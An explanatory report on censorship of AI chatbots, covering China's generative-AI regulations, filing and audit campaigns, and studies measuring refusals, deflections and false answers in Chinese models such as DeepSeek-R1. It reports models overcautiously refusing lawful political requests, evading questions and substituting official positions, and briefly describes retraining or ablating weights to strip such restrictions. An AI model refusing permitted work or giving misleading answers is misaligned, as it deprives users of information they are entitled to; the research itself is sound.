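# Government censorship of AI models, and whether restricting what models say is a systemic risk

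## What counts as censoring an AI model, and how does it differ from denying access?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models, and people use them to look things up, write, translate and program. Providers, the companies that develop the models or offer them to users, limit what the models will say. Governments do too, mostly through the providers. Some limits are narrow, such as a rule against mocking a monarch. Others remove a whole model from use, as a United States order did in June 2026 to Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In everyday speech, people call both censorship. Systemic risk is harm that spreads widely because many people depend on the same thing. The distinction matters when judging that risk, since a rule about answers and the loss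 of a model do different damage and call for different remedies.

### How a chat model comes to answer or refuse

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how these models produce text. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that turn any input into a probability for each possible next token. The program has no table of stored answers and writes a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step.

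After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training. They train it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, and they use people's preferences between answers as a reward signal, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Post-training produces refusals in the same way as helpful answers, by changing which continuations are likely, so that an apology becomes the most likely response to certain requests. Lin warns against picturing a neutral core under a removable mask, because the original text already carried the omissions and biases of the people who wrote and collected it.

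### The points at which someone can control an answer

Control starts with the training data. Developers leave out toxic, copyrighted or sexually explicit text, and Wang and Göksel complain in *AI Alignment Is Censorship* that even the makers of "open" models describe their criteria vaguely. A state can shape the training data without giving the developer any order. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of internet censorship have left large gaps in Chinese-language text, for instance on collective protest, and a model trained on that text will have the same gaps.

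During post-training, developers teach a model which requests to decline. The provider can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words, and can rewrite it without retraining the model. According to Wang and Göksel, in the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI added a line to ChatGPT's system prompt instructing it to refuse general requests about voting procedures.

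Filters are separate programs, from simple keyword lists to trained classifiers, that check what the user typed or what the model wrote. Lin reports that in DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. Filters can also block a question before it reaches the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat Taiwan's sovereignty, reports that sensitive questions to Qwen3 Max, a Chinese model, returned an error code for a rejected request, which suggests a filter on the server.

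The last control is the decision whether to offer the service, and if so, in which countries, to which customers and with which functions. Wang and Göksel observe that, among the layers inside the product, those closer to the user cost less to build and are easier to get around.

Only some of these controls remain in place when a model is downloaded. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the copy they get includes the effects of data selection and post-training, because both shape the weights. It doesn't include the provider's system prompt and filters, which stay on the provider's servers. The provider can also switch off its own service, but not copies already on other people's machines.

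Part of the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, is in the weights rather than in separate filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that this part carries over to models distilled from R1, meaning models trained to imitate it. Because R1's weights are open, other people can change them. Lin describes groups that retrained R1 on uncensored answers, and others that located and removed the parameters most associated with censorship. Both reported that their models kept most of their ability. With a closed model, outsiders cannot tell whether censorship comes from the weights or the filters, though they can sometimes rule out one source. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, researchers used ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and turned off those services'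 extra safety filters, so those filters did not cause the refusals they recorded.

### Two kinds of limit and three kinds of decision-maker

A content restriction limits what an available model will say or help with, while access denial withholds a whole model, or one of its functions, from some or all users. Content restrictions come from data selection, post-training, system prompts and filters, whereas access denial comes from a decision about whether to offer the service. A user who runs into a content restriction can rephrase the question or use the model for other tasks, and may never notice that anything is missing. Users who lose the whole model usually know it, but they lose its harmless uses as well as the disputed ones.

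Either kind of limit can come from a state's law or order, from a state that informally pressures a company (known as jawboning), or from a provider's own judgement. The two kinds of limit and three sources make six combinations. All the examples here are invented.

| Who decides | Content restriction | Access denial |
|---|---|---|
| A state, by law or order | A statute bans insults to the president, and a provider installs a filter that blocks them. | A ministry orders a provider to withdraw a model until inspectors have approved it. |
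| A state, by informal pressure | A minister telephones to complain about answers on a border dispute, and the provider retrains its model to avoid the subject. | Officials hint that a public contract is at stake, and the provider switches off image generation before an election. |
| A provider, by its own choice | A provider trains its model to decline jokes about any living politician, so as not to look partisan. | A provider reserves a model that is good at finding software flaws for a few vetted security firms. |

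The columns are usually easy to tell apart, but the rows often aren't, because it can be unclear whether a restriction came from the government or the company. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025), a survey of internet censorship, reports that Chinese mobile game publishers largely maintain their own lists of forbidden keywords, and nobody outside knows whether the lists began with the government. A company that expects trouble may restrict itself before any official asks it to. Public purchasing also makes the source hard to identify, because a government that buys only models with certain answers doesn't order anyone to change them, but a provider may feel it has little choice.

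### Which of these is censorship?

Pan and Xu define censorship as government-mandated content restrictions that companies carry out "under regulatory compulsion", the narrowest definition in this literature. It fits how modern states tend to censor, by delegating the deletion to private firms, and it makes clear who is responsible. It covers only the top-left cell of the grid. The definition is hard to apply in practice because a researcher who sees only a model's answers can count refusals and errors but cannot observe compulsion. Pan and Xu themselves say that their study does not establish that regulation caused what they measured.

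In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) first define censorship as the deliberate restriction, modification or suppression of a model's outputs, whoever decides on it. They then drop the requirement that it be deliberate, because testers can seldom establish intent. This makes censorship measurable, but it also means that an unplanned gap in the training data can count as censorship.

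Wang and Göksel also require intent, but their definition is otherwise broader. They count any intentional suppression of content by states or corporations, which makes all alignment, the industry's term for training a model to behave as its developers want, a form of censorship. They argue that the technical means are the same whatever the motive, and that the friendly word "alignment" obscures the power of those who use them. They concede that censorship "isn't always inherently objectionable". But if the word applies equally to a model that will not draft a phishing email and to one that will not discuss Tiananmen, calling something censorship is no longer a criticism in itself, and another standard is needed to distinguish the two cases.

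Under Zhang and Sastry's definition, denying access can also be censorship, because the definition includes the suppression of access to online information by governments, institutions or private parties. They give a court's blocking of the social network X in Brazil as an example, but note that some people dispute whether the ban attacked free expression, since Brazilians could use other platforms.

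Government-directed censorship is a useful middle term for the actions of states. It means the suppression of lawful or rights-protected expression that a state requires by law or order, or obtains by pressure, usually carried out by a company. This covers informal pressure, known as jawboning, which Pan and Xu's wording leaves out, while choices a provider makes freely can be judged separately. Without the phrase "rights-protected", a state could avoid the charge of censorship by outlawing the speech first.

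### The human-rights test

Human-rights law determines which expression has that protection. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. That right belongs to the person who types the request or reads the answer, so there is no need to decide whether a chatbot has rights. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out the conditions under which states may restrict the freedom.

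The restriction must be based on a law that is public, precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and does not give the officials who apply it unlimited discretion. It must serve one of a closed list of legitimate aims: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. It must be necessary, so the state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. It must also be proportionate, meaning the least intrusive measure that would achieve that aim. CELE (2025), a free-expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Argentina, holds that the same four conditions apply when AI mediates the restriction. Some lawyers count three conditions because they treat proportionality as part of necessity.

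Different types of intervention in the grid tend to have trouble with different conditions. A clear statute against insulting the president may satisfy legality but fail on necessity, since the Committee considers criticism of heads of state legitimate and has voiced concern about laws that protect them from insult. A minister's telephone call has trouble with legality because there is no law to cite. The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published in October 2025 by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works for free expression and privacy in technology, finds that legality is generally harder to satisfy for informal interventions. Access denial tends to have more trouble with proportionality. The brief gives the example of export controls, which often have a legal basis and a security purpose but can also cut off people in countries that have nothing to do with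 the threat.

The Covenant binds states. Providers come under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which give companies a responsibility to respect rights. The Oversight Board relies on those principles to judge companies against Article 19. The Article 19 test can therefore be used to criticize a provider's own choices, but failing it does not by itself breach the Covenant.

### One request, four outcomes

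Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a flyer criticising a head of state, to hand out at a protest.

In a refusal, the model openly declines. When the Oversight Board's researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the King of Thailand, it replied that it could not criticise him or violate the country's laws against insulting royalty. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often replied only "I can't help with that." A refusal lets the user know that something is missing, but the model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it did not make such material about any political figure, but it produced the flyer every time when the target was Donald Trump or Charles III.

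The form of a refusal can be a clue to its source. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and canned replies, which recur word for word across different questions, to filters, and refusals that the model composes afresh to post-training. Composed refusals also vary by chance, so the same request might succeed on a second try.

A model that deflects withholds the flyer without saying so. The user might receive advice on fonts and slogans, or a cheerful sheet about civic participation that mentions none of the ruler's faults. When the Oversight Board's researchers asked for satirical poems and got verses with no criticism in them, they counted these as refusals. Pan and Xu found a model that answered a question about internet censorship in China by describing how the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the blocking system known as the Great Firewall.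 In another reply, a model disputed the question, claiming that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Readers who do not already know the facts are unlikely to notice such gaps. To find them, Noels and colleagues check whether a model leaves out something that most other models mention, while *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answer.

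When a model gives false information, the user gets a flyer with a false claim in it, such as that the ruler has already freed the prisoners whose release the protesters demand. Pan and Xu report a real case in which a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about whether to call this censorship, because models also invent things when they were trained on little text about a subject. Noels and colleagues exclude such errors because they think a provider is unlikely to steer its model towards them. Pan and Xu count a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it withholds the truth and makes it harder to find, though they acknowledge that the error may be innocent. A pattern of false answers that follows political sensitivity would be better evidence of censorship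 than a single false answer.

A user who loses access can't use the model for anything, whether writing a flyer, translating a text or getting help with homework. They see a notice that the service is unavailable in their country, or the model no longer appears in the menu. A content rule can also lead to one person losing access. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship of whole conversations and accounts as well as single responses. Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, responded to certain prompts by suggesting a change of topic and then erased the conversation from the user's history.

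### Hard cases

Some limits are hard to classify as either censorship or denial of access. A provider worried about a law against insulting officials might block every request containing the name of a living person. A newsroom that bought the model to summarise politics could still log in, but could no longer use it for that purpose. Milder overreach already happens. DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice on a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The provider's filter is worded as a content restriction, but it should count as access denial if no ordinary use of the function remains, because the user's loss is then the same. If some ordinary use remains, the filter is an overbroad content restriction and should be narrowed. The UN Human Rights Committee draws a similar line for websites and search engines, saying that restrictions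 should generally be content-specific and that generic bans are incompatible with Article 19.

In the opposite case, someone withholds a model because of what it might say. For example, a regulator might refuse to license a chatbot because, in testing, it described a massacre the government denies. This denies access to the model, but because the reason is the content, it suppresses expression as surely as a filter would. General comment No. 34 rules out barring a system from publishing material solely because the material may be critical of the government. It also allows a ban on an entire publication only if the unlawful content cannot be separated from the rest. Applied to models, this second rule would require a regulator with a lawful objection to check first whether a filter or further post-training could remove the offending answers and leave the rest in use.

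A model withheld because it writes working code for attacks on hospitals would occupy the same cell, and its output is text too. The difference is that the state can try to prove a connection between the attack code and the harm, which it cannot do for the text in the first example. How to classify an order therefore depends on the true reason for it. The Global Network Initiative cautions that governments can use competition with rival powers as a pretext for interventions that do not respect rights. When officials keep their evidence secret, outsiders may be unable to tell which kind of order it is.

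## How does China require companies to censor their models?

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video), and did so by extending its existing internet censorship. Pan and Xu describe how Chinese internet companies monitor and remove content on their own platforms, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. The same arrangement now covers language models. A 2023 regulation names the forbidden content, and a technical standard translates these prohibitions into scored tests. Providers must file a service with the CAC before opening it to the public.

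### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with six other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

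Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms "the nation's image", incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The rest of the article deals with discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and transparency.

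Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of online content, so a company can't excuse a forbidden answer by blaming the user's prompt. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict the features they can use or cut them off, and it must keep records and report the matter.

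Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could shape opinion or help people organise, must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing under Article 17. The April 2023 draft required an assessment from every provider serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023), and the law firm Han Kun (2023) judged the final text more tolerant of immature services. The narrower wording seems to exempt very little in practice. According to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, developers must file all public-facing models before launch.

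Article 21 requires regulators to penalise most violations under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Criminal cases go to the courts. Article 20 provides for "technical measures" against services from abroad that break the rules. In practice this means blocking them, as China had already begun to do with ChatGPT in February 2023.

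### One service from training to launch

The Measures don't set a limit on forbidden content or a method of testing for it. Both are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. The first eight repeat the political clause of Article 4 almost word for word, and nine more concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

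A company building a chatbot for the general public must check a random sample from each website, data supplier or open dataset before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection, then filters the remaining data with keywords, trained classifiers or human reviewers. An assessor later inspects by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. A machine check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must be clean. If the company uses foreign data, which includes material from Taiwan and Hong Kong, it must mix it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard doesn't specify the proportion.

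During post-training, the company must treat the safety of answers as one of its main measures of quality. At least one reviewer must approve each example used to teach the model safe behaviour. The model's answers are then tested with questions from three banks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by machine | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
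| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, and topics such as gender and health | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% pass mark applies to what the model produces before any further processing, and the company adds filters on top. The company needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, and must update it at least weekly. Once the service is running, the company screens what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It also employs monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword filter, which the provider updates whenever the phone is online.

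The last row of the table limits excessive refusal, and the standard's main text also requires models to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit illegal content. This protection is weaker than it appears. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, points out that the harmless questions used in the test are not public and that the companies most likely write them. A model can therefore pass while refusing many innocent questions close to a sensitive subject. Developers of specialised models may also leave subjects outside the model's field out of the bank of questions to answer, but they must then put those subjects in the bank of questions to refuse. To pass, a medical chatbot might have to decline harmless questions about Chinese history.

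It is unclear how binding these numbers are. The 5% ceiling for data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text of the standard, while the keyword library, question banks and refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CEIAS argues that they are more than advice, because a provider must submit a 2,000-question test set to obtain approval. This is plausible, since the drafters wrote the standard partly to support the filing procedure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, is less sure that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

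### Filing, audits and campaigns

Providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications that only call a filed model follow a lighter procedure with the CAC's local offices, which had registered 955 of them. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

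ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the totals don't equal the number of models or companies. Qian found that the registry lists families of models and seldom shows new versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The standard expects companies to do a new safety assessment after an important update, but they do it in-house. The public record therefore contains little evidence of whether a model that passed in one year would still pass in the next.

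The CAC also audits models itself. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which described specialised CAC teams that checked whether models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions. The regulator also runs campaigns, in which local offices and companies work through a list of targets for a few months.

The CAC's first campaign on AI misuse ran from April to July 2025. According to the CAC's report, which Pan and Xu quote, the model developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting text from the web. The CAC also reported that the security company 360 and another firm, DeepInsight Technology, improved their programs for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". This is unusually direct evidence because the regulator itself names political content among the content that companies filtered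 more accurately under its campaign. But it is still the regulator's account, with no tests from before and after the campaign.

Much of the campaign targeted non-political content. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that targets in Shanghai included tools that undress people in photographs and the cloning of faces and voices without consent. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that by June the CAC had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items nationwide. These totals don't separate political speech from fraud and pornography, so they don't show how much political speech the campaign removed.

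A second campaign began in April 2026 and focused more closely on the models themselves. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak filters, unsafe training data and poor safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. The CAC acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, over 6 million items of content and nine open-source datasets, according to its July statement in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The statement also reports that Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, Zhipu built a checking model to catch users who reverse the intent of a conversation over several turns, and Huawei began to check filings in its app store. In the second phase, the CAC pressed the makers of four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, to check their own services and block more content harmful to minors, according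 to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

New rules on human-like interaction, which cover services that simulate human behaviour, took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The Cyberspace Administration of China now mentions these services separately in its notices and counted one among the new filings of September and October. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, wants to speed up work on a full AI law, according to the same bulletin.

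### Why companies restrict more than the rules demand

Political scientists call this arrangement delegated enforcement. The state decides what models may not say, and companies filter the output and face penalties when too much prohibited content gets through. Companies also helped write the technical rules. The Standardization Administration of China lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafters, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

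A company risks much more when its model gives a forbidden answer than when it refuses a harmless question. Regulators can respond to a forbidden answer by ordering corrections or suspending the service, whereas a needless refusal annoys a user, who will often ask something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good answer to a borderline question is worth 1 yuan to the company and a penalty would cost it 10,000 yuan. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 10,000. Vague prohibitions give companies even more reason to refuse, because nobody can be that sure that an answer about a corrupt mayor or a factory strike will not harm the nation's image.

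Companies also have reasons to avoid refusing too often. Users can leave a chatbot that does so, and the standard's 5% limit discourages it. Companies also seem to have some discretion in how they apply the rules. In tests by CEIAS, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM replaced answers with official Chinese positions much less often than DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi did, although all four developers work under the same rules.

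### The official case, and which duties are political

The Chinese government presents the rules as serving public safety and orderly development. The stated aims of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Under Article 3, regulation is to be "tolerant and cautious" and give development and security equal weight. When the CAC opened the 2026 campaign, it spoke of disinformation and the rights of minors, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

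This case has substance. *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng*, a VietTimes report on the campaign's second phase, lists offences including fake pictures of disasters, invented AI personas used to deceive elderly people into buying goods, and chatbots that produced sexual content harmful to children. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*. False or abusive material can therefore reach a very large public, and the rules have evidently not stopped people from adopting the technology.

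Many of the duties also resemble those in other countries. Providers must have consent or another legal ground for using personal data, respect copyright, prevent discrimination, label synthetic images and video, and handle complaints. European Union law contains duties of the same type, and many countries prohibit incitement to terrorism or ethnic hatred. The political duties protect the state and the ruling party from criticism. They require providers to uphold the official values and to avoid harming the nation's image or undermining national unity or social stability. The Standardization Administration of China puts both types of duty under one heading and counts both pornography and subversion as violations of the core socialist values. A high pass rate under that heading therefore doesn't show which of the two a company has blocked.

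China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so this report uses Article 19 as a standard for comparison, not as binding law. Article 19 does not include protecting a nation's image among the aims for which a state may restrict expression. Social stability could count as public order, but the state would still have to show that the restriction is necessary. China's test for launching a chatbot has no such requirement, and an answer fails if it contains the listed content.

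## What do tests of Chinese models show?

China's rules set out what a model should refuse. To find out how models on the market behave, researchers ask Chinese models political questions and compare the answers with those of models from elsewhere. Early studies mostly counted refusals. Later ones change one detail of a request at a time, or look for answers that seem complete but omit or replace facts.

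### Refusal rates up to early 2025

Pan and Xu's study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, is the baseline for this research. They asked four Chinese and five American models, all from 2023 to early 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Because refusals vary by chance, they repeated the questions in 100 separate conversations per model, but fewer with Ernie Bot at some settings.

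When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The Chinese models differed from the American ones much more clearly in how often they refused to answer than in how accurate their answers were. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only about 8%, no worse than for the American models.

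Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the refusals. One is that censors' deletions left gaps in Chinese-language training text. If that were the whole explanation, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that Baidu's censored search engine still covers. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. If the gap came only from Chinese companies having weaker technology or different customers, it should appear on harmless subjects too. Training text and technology may still contribute, but they don't account for the whole difference.

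### Why a censor might fear organising more than criticism

A high refusal rate could come from a political rule or from general caution. To tell them apart, researchers need to predict which requests a political censor would object to most. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its prediction on earlier research on Chinese social media.

In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that even harsh criticism of the Chinese government could stay online, while censors disproportionately removed posts with collective-action potential, meaning posts that could help people organise rather than just state an opinion.

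The reasoning is that joining a protest is dangerous if few people come and safer in a large crowd, so each person's decision depends on how many others they expect to come. Under repression people hide their views, so nobody knows how many others are unhappy. A public call to gather removes some of that uncertainty for everyone at once. Criticism that doesn't organise people is less of a threat to rulers, and can even help them by exposing corrupt officials and failing policies.

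The theory predicts that a government that fears organising of any kind will restrict even rallies in its own favour, whereas one that only disliked opposition would leave its supporters alone.

### The same request in Guangzhou, Lyon and Riverton

Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. The requests covered 18 policies, such as a minimum wage, pension reform and rules on online speech. Half involved organising other people, such as for a protest, a petition or a one-day strike. The other half involved research and writing that the person would do alone. Within each half, equal numbers supported and opposed the government's policy.

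Every request came in three versions, identical except for the names of the government and two cities. The minimum-wage requests named Guangzhou and Wuhan in the Chinese version, Lyon and Marseille in the foreign version, and Riverton and Oakvale in the invented version. Another 12 requests were about non-political activities such as a charity book drive.

The researchers sent all of these in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, one from each country. Two AI reviewers classified the replies, and their labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480.

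| Share of political requests refused | China | Foreign country | Invented place | Organising others | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China but 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country, a gap that general caution can't explain. A reaction to place names as such can't explain it either, because invented towns produced almost the same result as foreign cities. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it withheld the plan and directed the user to official channels.

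The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points when a request involved organising other people, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. The models refused 53.7% of requests for help organising support for the government, but only 41.7% of requests for help with one person's written opposition to it. A ban only on criticism would produce the opposite order, so this result favours the collective-action theory. A general tendency to refuse help with organising probably doesn't explain the result, because organising a non-political event raised refusals by only 8 points, although that figure is based on 12 requests.

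Other results fit the theory less well. According to King, Pan and Roberts, Chinese censors tolerate a good deal of criticism, yet the models refused about 42% of critical requests that involved no organising. The rate must have been higher for requests about China. Half of those requests involved no organising, and the models refused 86.1% of the full set. Even if they refused every request to organise, they must have refused at least 72% of the rest.

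Liu and colleagues also expected organising to make the most difference in requests about China. Their totals imply a difference of at most 28 points for those requests and an average difference of at least 27 points for requests about foreign and invented places. The Chinese models therefore seem to have two separate tendencies: they refuse most political requests about China, and they are reluctant to help with political organising anywhere.

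The models can tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solo criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Doubao refused some of the classification tasks too. The broad refusals therefore don't come from confusing the two. They are consistent with companies refusing too much because they could be penalised for refusing too little.

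The researchers also repeated the experiment on the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising was almost unchanged, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. This is partly because the models deflected more often, by pointing to official channels or qualifying the answer so heavily that it gave little help. They deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting both deflections and refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English. The Chinese-language figures are preliminary because the researchers have not yet settled the cases on which the two AI reviewers disagreed.

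American models showed the same tendencies more weakly. They refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Their refusals rose by about 7 percentage points when a request involved organising in support of the government, and by about 22 when it involved organising against the government. One possible reason is user safety, since someone could go to prison for organising a protest in China. The experiment can't show whether American or Chinese models refused for this reason or because of political restrictions.

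Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence that Chinese models are more reluctant than American ones to engage with politics in general. They took 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election, from a set adapted from Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval, and matched them with 58 non-political requests of similar harmfulness. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two labelled groups of four, about 24% gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243), so the result could easily be due to chance. It also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models.

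### Answers that omit or replace the facts

DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning, so researchers can find some omissions that counting refusals would miss. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, researchers at the University of Southern California took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had suppressed and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic.

R1 returned an error or a blank reply for only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), its reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. The most affected subjects were the legal system, politics and history. Technology, the environment and 20 control topics, such as the death of Elizabeth II, showed no such cases.

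The researchers also looked for subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer that R1 should have given. R1's answers contained words such as "oversight", "media" and "government" less often than V3's replies did. This is weaker evidence, because V3 has restrictions of its own and two models can word an answer differently for reasons unrelated to politics. The study's suggestion that R1 sometimes adds propaganda has even weaker support, because it rests on words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the party newspaper *People's Daily* but also in ordinary prose.

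A keyword test also passes answers that name the topic and then repeat the official position, as R1's often do. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 would not answer properly but that three American models did not flag as unsafe. For 97% of them, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China, and for the rest it refused openly. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

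Naseh and colleagues kept only the questions that triggered such replies, so their collection can't show how often R1 restricts its answers. To measure that, they wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 gave a stock reply or a refusal to every question on 66 of the subjects. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at 67%.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* attributes its own much lower figures to a difference in models, assuming that Naseh and colleagues tested smaller and stricter versions of R1. But Naseh and colleagues' high rates come from the full model. A likelier reason for the gap is that they counted stock replies as censorship, while the keyword test mostly did not. The two teams also asked different questions, mostly in different languages.

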